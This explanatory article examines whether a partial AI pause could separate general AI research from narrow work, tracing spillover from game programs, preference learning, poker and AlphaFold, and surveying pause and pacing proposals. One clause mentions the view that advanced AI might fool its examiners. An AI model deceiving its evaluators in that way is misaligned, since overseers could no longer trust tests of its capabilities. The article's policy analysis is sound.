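# Separating general AI research from narrow applications under a partial pause

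## What a partial pause is and what it has to separate

A partial pause is a halt or slowdown that covers some work on artificial intelligence (AI) and explicitly permits the rest. The people who propose one usually want to stop, or at least delay, AI that could match or outdo humans at nearly everything, because they fear nobody could control it. They also want to keep AI that predicts protein shapes, reads X-rays or drives cars. To do both, somebody has to decide which research advances general AI and which does not. This is hard because the two share methods, staff and machines.

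### Basic terms

A narrow system is built to do one task or a small family of related tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is an example. A general-purpose model can do many tasks competently, including tasks that nobody specifically built it for. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, can write software, translate text and summarise contracts. Many systems fall between the two.

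Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across essentially all cognitive tasks. People disagree about how close present models come, so the usual example is a hypothetical system that could take over the jobs of an AI researcher, an accountant and a novelist. Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could out-think both the best mathematicians and the best military planners.

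Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. During training, a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs on example data improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four million billion billion operations, for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's language model from early 2025.

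Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, which uses broad data such as text from the web. Pretraining is a big enough undertaking that companies schedule it well ahead. Anthropic, for example, moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) from November 2026 to January 2027 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The later stages, called post-training, shape a model's behaviour and skills. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training a model it had already pretrained, rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. A rule that banned only new pretraining would therefore have allowed R1.

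### Systems, training runs and research

A rule can act on finished systems, on training runs or on research projects.

Finished systems are the easiest to judge, because a regulator can test them and watch how customers use them, but by then a dangerous system may already exist. Scher and colleagues want governments to step in before anyone trains one, because once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments must police its use as well as the training of new models.

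A frontier training run uses thousands of specialised chips in particular buildings over particular weeks, so inspectors could in principle find and measure it. But stopping the run does not stop the research around it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before each new frontier model is allowed to help improve its successors. By the same modelling, this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout. These estimates come from a speculative model, which Lifland thinks somewhat understates the first delay, and they compare a one-time delay with a recurring one. The direction is still plausible,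 because researchers waiting for a big run can keep improving the recipe for it.

Research projects are the hardest to sort, because their product is knowledge. A regulator has to classify a project before its results exist. Once they do, anyone who learns of them can easily use them for something else without asking, and no authority can take them back. Regulators enforcing a partial pause therefore have to consider all the later uses of a project's results, not only the first use described in its stated purpose.

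The transformer shows that research on a narrow task can advance general AI. Google researchers introduced this neural network design in 2017 in a paper on machine translation, a fairly narrow task. An official who read the proposal in 2016 would probably have classified it as translation research. Nearly all of today's large language models descend from it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

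### How results travel

Spillover means using a result from work on one problem to advance AI on others. It can happen through methods, people, hardware and software, and proof that an approach works.

Methods can spread, as the transformer did. Publication makes this easy, and AI companies sometimes count on it. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that part of the company's strategy is to publish safety techniques that other companies can adopt. Companies can adopt other published methods in the same way.

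Researchers have skills that aren't written down in any paper. When Anthropic postponed its pretraining run, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to areas such as alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The company evidently thinks much of their expertise transfers, though we can't tell how well from the move alone. If it does transfer, engineers on a permitted narrow project could presumably switch to general models about as easily. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop, so it matters a good deal what those people work on during a pause.

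Narrow applications and general AI research also use the same hardware and software. Chip makers first developed graphics processors for video games, and a cluster of their modern versions that can train a large protein model can also train a language model. The programs that spread a calculation over thousands of chips work for both too. A permitted industry that spends money on chips and better tools therefore improves the equipment for prohibited work, even if they share no ideas.

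The knowledge that an approach works can spread even when the method stays secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the details secret. DeepSeek published R1, which works in a similar way, about four months later. Both are general-purpose models, but knowledge can spread from narrow systems to general ones in the same way. A rival who knows that a problem has a solution takes much less risk in spending money to find it. Restrictions on publishing would do little to prevent this, because a product launch also reveals that the approach works.

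### Two ways to get it wrong

Any sorting rule will wrongly permit some work that advances general AI and wrongly prohibit some that does not. Nora Belrose, a researcher who opposed a pause in a 2023 debate, raised both worries. She predicted that laboratories would get projects "allowed on a technicality", for example by building models with fewer parameters (weights) than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently. She also expected safety research to slow down while officials checked whether it might make AI more capable. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of that debate, quotes both predictions.

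Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 projects advance general AI, and that a rule stops 90% of those and 10% of the others. It wrongly permits 5 projects and wrongly prohibits 95, so about two thirds of the 140 projects it stops do not advance general AI. Loosening the rule would permit more of the 95 but also more of the 50.

How much each error matters depends on how dangerous one thinks general AI is and on how widely leaked results spread. A rule that catches 90% of general research achieves most of its purpose if the five results it misses stay with the five teams that found them, but it may achieve much less if everyone can copy them. Wrongly prohibiting a project, such as a tool for finding cancers earlier, also harms people, but they are hard to count because they never learn what they missed.

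### Where proposals have drawn the line

The best-known early proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and wanted research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May and more than 30,000 within a year, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024).

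The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that training compute is a good proxy for whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. The pause would not affect other research or products already on the market. This exempted narrow systems, if they were small enough, and research on methods, including methods that would get more out of a model of GPT-4's size. Participants in the debate that Astral Codex Ten covered later that year roughly agreed on this scope. They would ban frontier models and leave smaller models and new uses of existing ones either unrestricted or under a regulator like the one for medicines. They argued mainly about when to pause, for how long, and whether a pause would backfire.

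Two and a half years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing a specific end product, superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025, and the statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Its preamble contrasts superintelligence with "innovative AI tools", which its drafters welcome.

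The text is short, and its supporters read it differently. The preamble refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most", a threshold that a model could reach much sooner. A signatory writing in Asia Times took the statement as a call for superintelligence research to stop. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, described it in the announcement as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Under either reading, a laboratory still could not tell which of the experiments it has planned for next month it should cancel.

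The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, is far more specific. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, with explicit exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the political will for their plan does not exist.

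In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the industry, and attention moved to the speed of progress. In July, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that this process had begun and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed his essay (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In November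 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

These proposals are explicitly slowdowns. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and in November that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Some critics find this far too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares pacing to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Lifland wants companies to pause AI R&D as soon as possible while governments negotiate. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objected instead that slowing down lets adversaries catch up.

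On the narrower matter of whether anyone can separate general from narrow work, there are three main positions:

- Regulators can draw the line well enough, as Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the historian Yuval Noah Harari imply when they call for powerful, controllable tools in place of superintelligence.
- They can draw it only by restricting research as well as training, which is the view of Scher and colleagues, because better algorithms would otherwise make up for the missing compute.
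- They cannot draw it, so that a pause must either be broad, as some who expect advanced AI to fool its examiners conclude, or not happen at all, the conclusion Belrose reached from loopholes and a long list of other harms.

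## How research on games fed general AI methods

Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI trace parts of today's general-purpose models back to research on games. They are clearly right in some cases, but in others the link is weaker than they suggest, and a few famous game programs contributed very little to general AI. An official enforcing a partial pause would be inclined to leave game research alone, because a program that plays Go or poker can usually do nothing else.

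Most of this research used reinforcement learning. A program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Games suit this method because the score can serve as the reward and a computer can play millions of games at little expense without breaking anything.

### Self-play and tree search

Go has far too many positions for a computer to search them all. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) therefore built AlphaGo with two neural networks to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations branch by branch, as Silver and Hassabis explained in *AlphaGo* (2016). A policy network narrowed the choice of moves to explore. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves by human experts, until it predicted the expert's choice 57% of the time, and then improved it through games between copies of the program. A value network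 estimated who would win from a given position, which helped AlphaGo judge positions without playing every game to its end. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

In 2017 DeepMind stopped using human games to train its Go program. The new version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis write that they also dropped hand-made descriptions of the board, the split into two networks, and rollouts, the fast random games that earlier Go programs used to judge a position. They say all these changes made the system more general as well as stronger.

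The self-play loop, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues set out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, runs as follows:

1. The network looks at the board and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the winner, v.
2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations from that position. Each one follows the moves with the best average result so far, plus a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus steers the search towards promising moves that it has neglected.
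3. The moves that the search visited most get the highest probabilities in a new list, **π**, and the program picks its move from that list.
4. At the end of the game the program records the winner as z, which is +1 or −1, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises low probabilities for moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which usually find better moves than the network's first guess and so give it something better to imitate.

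After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. An identical network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Game research also drew on general research, so not all of the gain came from self-play. A residual network, a design that DeepMind borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

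AlphaZero followed in December 2017, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its predecessor had relied on a Go board looking the same when rotated or reflected, which is not true of chess. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, and it had almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), though a separate network was trained for each game. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and then lost none of 100 games to it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong. That generality covered only three board games, in all of which both players see everything.

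AlphaZero needed the rules of a game to work out what would follow from each move it considered, and few real problems come with such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the screen or board into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. Another takes that state and a possible move, and outputs the next state and the expected reward. A third estimates the best moves and the likely outcome from each state. The network is trained only to predict rewards, moves and outcomes correctly, so the hidden state need not resemble the real board.

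MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games. But planning helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the gain levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. The team said that earlier planning programs could not be used in robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants because those fields lacked a simulator.

| Program | What DeepMind supplied | What it played |
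|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, hand-made features, rules | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, including the board's symmetries | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | Only the results of its own moves | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

An official who classified projects by their task would have allowed AlphaGo in 2014 as a program for one board game. An official who classified them by the developers' ambitions would have stopped it. Silver and Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that their methods were general purpose and that they hoped to extend them to climate modelling and disease analysis. A year later, *DeepMind's work in 2016* (Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg, 2017) described general-purpose learning systems as the focus of the laboratory's long-term research. But that ambition covered the whole laboratory, so the official would have had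 to stop its work on energy use and medicine too. AlphaZero would have been easier to classify because its developers put the word "general" in the title of their paper, but they had already published the training loop by then.

### From board games to mathematics and Gemini

DeepMind then turned other problems into games. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) framed the search for methods with fewer steps as a single-player game. The player starts from a three-dimensional grid that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the grid and corresponds to one multiplication in the finished algorithm. The player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible.

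AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's combination of a network and a tree search. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the best known method, from 1969, took 49. Each turn in AlphaTensor's game offers more than 10¹² possible moves, compared with hundreds in Go, so its developers had to sample moves instead of listing them, design a new network based on the transformer, and add artificial practice problems. They also tuned algorithms to run faster on particular chips. Faster matrix multiplication speeds up any neural network, including general ones, if developers adopt it, though an official would probably have classified the project as mathematics.

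AlphaProof, a narrow system that writes mathematical proofs, is the clearest successor. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it as AlphaZero-inspired in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Each move is a step in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every proof, so Lean serves the same purpose as the rules of Go. The search and the learning loop came from AlphaZero, and much of the rest came from language models. The team pretrained the network, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words or symbols) of code and mathematics. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a proof program needs many different statements to practise on. To produce them, the team relied on a general-purpose model, using a version of Google's Gemini to turn about a million problems in ordinary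 language into 80 million formal ones.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised geometry program, together scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. A year later a version of Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Accounts differ on whether this was a success for methods from Go. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that the approach was inspired by AlphaGo. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025), who led the work, do not mention AlphaGo and credit parallel thinking (exploring several solutions at once), new reinforcement-learning techniques and a collection of good solutions.

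Hassabis also writes that Gemini's newest versions reason partly with methods from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, without saying which. He was marking AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, which may have encouraged him to emphasize the connection. Practice at other companies suggests that the general approach has carried over better than the specific techniques. Developers of leading models now routinely let a model attempt problems, check the answers automatically, and reinforce what worked, which broadly resembles self-play. But DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2025 that they had tried one of the specific techniques, tree search guided by a value network, while developing R1 and could not make it work at scale, partly because text offers so many more possible continuations than a board game.

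Some of the researchers who built game-playing systems later worked on other AI projects. David Silver, Julian Schrittwieser, Thomas Hubert and Demis Hassabis all co-wrote the papers on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, MuZero, AlphaTensor and AlphaProof. Edward Lockhart worked on MuZero and AlphaProof before helping to lead the Gemini project.

### Learning from human preferences

A game of Go has a clear winner, but it is much harder to write a scoring rule for cleaning a table, and harder still for giving a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried letting people do the scoring. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They used the answers to train a second network, the reward model,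 to predict people's choices. The program then practised to get higher scores from the reward model while people continued to compare new clips.

The reward model gives a score to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the reward model gives two options equal total reward, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance that the person will prefer the higher-scoring option is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players predicts who will win. In practice, they averaged several reward models and assumed that people answer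 at random 10% of the time.

People judged less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots that received the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In one game the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of it are hard to judge. The method did best on tasks for which a score is hard to write. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot could do repeated backflips. People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the beginning, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

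From 2019, OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models, first for short pieces of text and then for summaries. In early 2022 they used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and that November they used it for ChatGPT. The basic method stayed the same, but raters now compared answers to the same request instead of video clips, the reward model scored a whole answer at once, and an algorithm called PPO did the reinforcement learning. A big difference is that the 2017 programs started from scratch, while a chat assistant starts as a pretrained language model that can already write. Preference learning made that ability much easier to use. OpenAI reported that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

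An official would probably not have stopped Christiano and colleagues' project in 2017, which used old video games and toy robots. They estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour, so no plausible limit on computing would have applied to it. Their stated aim was to communicate complex goals to AI systems, and they cited the safety worry that such systems would pursue the wrong ones. The signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted more research of roughly this kind during their proposed pause. Yet the project probably did more than any of the board-game programs to turn language models into products that people wanted to use, and so to attract money for larger models. To prevent that, an official would have had to stop one of the most practical pieces of alignment research of its time, which is close to what Belrose feared from a pause.

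Companies still use preference learning, although they disclose little about how they train their newest models. AI models now do much of the judging that people once did, and developers have added extensive training on problems with checkable answers.

### Poker and extra thinking time

A program can also get better results by computing for longer before it acts. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead before each move. When the same network played its first guess without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

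Noam Brown came to the same idea through poker. In Brown (2026), *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, he recalls that research groups used to enter programs in an annual competition, which became a contest to build the largest model. In 2015 his group at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four leading professionals to 80,000 hands. Its program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per 100 hands. Brown and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, then concentrated on planning during play. Their next program, Libratus, computed a new, more detailed strategy for the current situation instead of relying only on one computed in advance. In 2017 it beat four top professionals convincingly.

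Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on o1. Language models of the time answered immediately, and a typical reply cost less than a cent to produce, so he asked whether there was a general way to let them compute for longer. Others had already found partial answers. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Developers could also generate many solutions and take the most common answer, which raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the benefit levelled off before 100 solutions.

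Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 go further, because reinforcement learning trains them to make good use of a long chain of thought. In an early version of R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and reinforced the better ones. Accuracy and answer length rose together. Poker seems to have contributed a researcher who was convinced that extra computing at the moment of decision would improve results, but none of this uses a poker algorithm. In notes on the lecture, titled *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu makes a similarly modest claim, that reasoning models mirror the earlier poker and Go systems.

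Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the gain was roughly equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute. That is a little more than the factor of 7.2 that Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer, though the two figures come from different methods. Epoch AI also used tests in science and mathematics, where long reasoning helps most. Since then, developers have kept extending the thinking time. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Software that coordinates models now keeps them working for days or weeks. Long reasoning is standard in today's leading models, but Brown attributes most of AI's progress since 2019 to more data and computing.

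In 2017 an official would have seen a university project on game theory and approved it. Studying the proposal carefully wouldn't have changed much, because the models that could use the idea did not exist. The hosts of Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with Brown, note that this kind of reasoning became possible only after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

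### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It was at least as famous as AlphaGo, but its methods were hardly used outside board games.

Chess programs like IBM's Deep Blue judge a position by adding up features that experts have chosen, such as the value of the remaining pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. They combine this with alpha-beta search, which skips any line of play that cannot affect the choice of move, and with many shortcuts that make sense only in chess. Stockfish, which AlphaZero later overtook, examined 70 million positions a second in this way, against AlphaZero's 80,000. In the paper introducing AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues wrote that such systems "cannot be generalised to other problems without significant human effort". Shogi programmers adopted a similar design, but it needed new expert knowledge of shogi.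 Deep Blue also relied on hundreds of custom chips that, unlike graphics processors, could only analyse chess positions.

An official who classified Deep Blue as narrow would therefore have been right, and could have seen this from its design, because experts would have had to write new features by hand for any new use. The official could have used the same test to distinguish Deep Blue from AlphaGo Zero, which needed only the rules and a great deal of practice.

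Deep Blue did leave one general lesson. Brown ends his lecture with a passage from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods that exploit more computing, above all search and learning, win in the long run. One of his examples is Deep Blue's victory by massive search. Many researchers who have never used chess code accept the argument, and it has encouraged companies to spend heavily on computing. No rule about methods could have stopped this lesson from spreading, since anyone who read about the match could draw it.

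### StarCraft and Dota

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games in which players act in real time, see only part of the map and plan many minutes ahead. Around 2018 they looked like a much better route to general AI than Go, because the real world is also messy and partly hidden. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players and reached the game's top league. In April of that year OpenAI Five, a team of five programs, beat the world champions at Dota 2.

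Both projects took enormous effort. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar began by imitating human games. It then played in a league of rival programs trained to exploit each other's weaknesses. It did not use tree search. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months, but it could still handle only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters when it played the champions.

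The finished programs contributed nothing to general AI. Neither could play a different video game or write a sentence, and both companies moved on to other work. AlphaStar's league, in which it trained against a population of specialised opponents, has no obvious counterpart in the training of today's leading models. Both projects had superb engineers, vast computing budgets and explicitly general ambitions, yet they influenced chat assistants less clearly than a week's worth of clip comparisons on Atari did. They are a serious counter-example to the idea that impressive work on hard games naturally turns into general methods.

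OpenAI Five, which played Dota, learned with PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. OpenAI had already published PPO and tested it on simpler games and simulated robots, but the Dota project showed that it kept working at a huge scale. OpenAI also used the same training software for a robot hand. Researchers moved from Dota and StarCraft to general models, as they had from Go. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, led research on OpenAI Five before he led the development of GPT-4. Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar, became one of the technical leaders of Gemini. It is unclear how much their experience with games helped them.

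Officials who judged by the task would have permitted both projects as video-game research. Officials who looked at computing budgets or at the companies' ambitions would have had good reason to stop them, because they were among the largest reinforcement-learning runs of the time and the laboratories openly aimed for general AI. The same officials would have let the $25 experiments on human preferences go ahead.

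## What protein modelling and robotics gave to general AI, and what they took

Research on games produced several methods that general models now use. Protein modelling has mostly taken methods from general AI research instead. DeepMind built AlphaFold largely from ideas that other researchers had developed for text and images, and it is hard to find any part of it that developers of general models later adopted. Robotics has both contributed methods and taken them. Researchers who used simulated walking robots as a test problem developed the algorithm that OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT, and robots and cars increasingly run on models that began as general ones.

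Letting a narrow field continue weakens a partial pause if the field mostly contributes to general AI. If the field mostly borrows from general AI, letting it continue does little harm, but stopping general AI may cut it off from new methods and models.

### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. By 2021 biologists had worked out the shapes of about 100,000 proteins by experiment, often spending months or years on each, but they knew the amino-acid sequences of billions. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence.

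DeepMind entered the second version, AlphaFold 2, in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test on structures that nobody has yet made public. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8. According to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the program works as follows:

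1. It searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences with the target. Two positions that tend to change together over the course of evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein.
2. It keeps two tables of numbers. One represents the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target, which comes to encode how the two lie relative to each other. A stack of 48 network blocks, called the Evoformer, updates both tables and passes information between them.
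3. Within each block, triangle updates make the pair table geometrically consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A cannot be more than 9 from C. The network therefore revises its entry for each pair by using the other two sides of every triangle to which the pair belongs.
4. A structure module turns the tables into positions. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place.
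5. The program feeds the result back through the whole network several times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling.

DeepMind trained the network on structures from the public Protein Data Bank, using 128 cores of Google's TPU chips for about 11 days. It then used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, and trained a new network on a mixture of these predictions and the experimental data.

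The triangle updates were new, and so was the form of attention in the structure module, which takes account of positions in space. Much of the rest came from elsewhere:

| Part of AlphaFold | Where similar methods came from | What it does in AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Language models | Weighs information from distant parts of the chain |
| Axial attention | Image models | Applies attention along the rows and columns of a table |
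| Masked training | BERT, a Google language model from 2018 | Hides some amino acids and trains the network to fill them in |
| Training on its own predictions | Image classification | Makes use of proteins whose structure nobody has measured |
| Recycling | Computer vision | Refines a rough structure over several passes |
| Diffusion (AlphaFold 3 only) | Image generators | Turns random atom positions into a structure |

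AlphaFold 3 added diffusion to AlphaFold in 2024 and also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the new part as "a relatively standard diffusion approach". Training adds random noise to the true coordinates of the atoms, and the network learns to recover them. It learns local chemistry from small amounts of noise and the overall shape from large amounts. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step, much as an image generator does with pixels.

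The borrowed method made AlphaFold 3 prone to hallucination, a familiar fault of generative models. At first it invented tidy structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this by also training it on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version, which drew such stretches as long, loose loops. They also dropped the design that made AlphaFold 2 treat a rotated protein as the same protein, after finding that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced its accuracy only slightly.

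Each version of AlphaFold was thus less specific to proteins than the last, and other developers have gone further. Apple's SimpleFold uses only general-purpose transformer blocks and treats the amino-acid sequence like the text prompt of an image generator. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, report that its largest version, with 3 billion parameters, is competitive with the best specialised programs. But they trained it on about 9 million structures, nearly all predicted by earlier programs, including AlphaFold, so it doesn't show that a general design could have solved the problem in 2020 from experimental data alone. ByteDance's *SeedFold* (2025) cites the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with little change in design, as a reason to ask whether folding models should simply be larger.

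The specialised parts have not disappeared, however. Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*, still describe triangle operations, the field's most distinctive component, as core to protein models, and point to experiments in which accuracy fell without them. A chain of L amino acids has L² pairs, and each pair needs information from L possible third corners, so the computation grows with L³. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about a billion such combinations. Moradzadeh and colleagues cut the growth to L² log L with a replacement that trained 2.8 times as fast, on average, as an optimised version of triangle attention. They adapted it from Hyena, a method that other researchers had developed for long sequences such as text.

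### Protein language models

A protein language model treats an amino-acid sequence as text in an alphabet of 20 letters. Developers hide some of the letters and train a transformer to fill them in, by reducing the loss

L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | visible letters)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions i, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter xᵢ. A model that guesses evenly among the 20 letters has a loss of log 20, or about 3.0, for each hidden letter. The loss falls as the model learns which letters are plausible in which surroundings. Nothing in the formula is about proteins, and BERT's developers had used the same one for English.

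To fill the gaps well, a model has to learn patterns that reflect how proteins fold and what they do. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, trained such a model on 250 million sequences and found in 2021 that it had learned a good deal about structure, although its training data included no structures. Its successor, ESM-2, can support structure prediction without a search for related proteins. This helps with "orphan" proteins, which have few known relatives. SimpleFold uses a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 to encode every sequence it folds.

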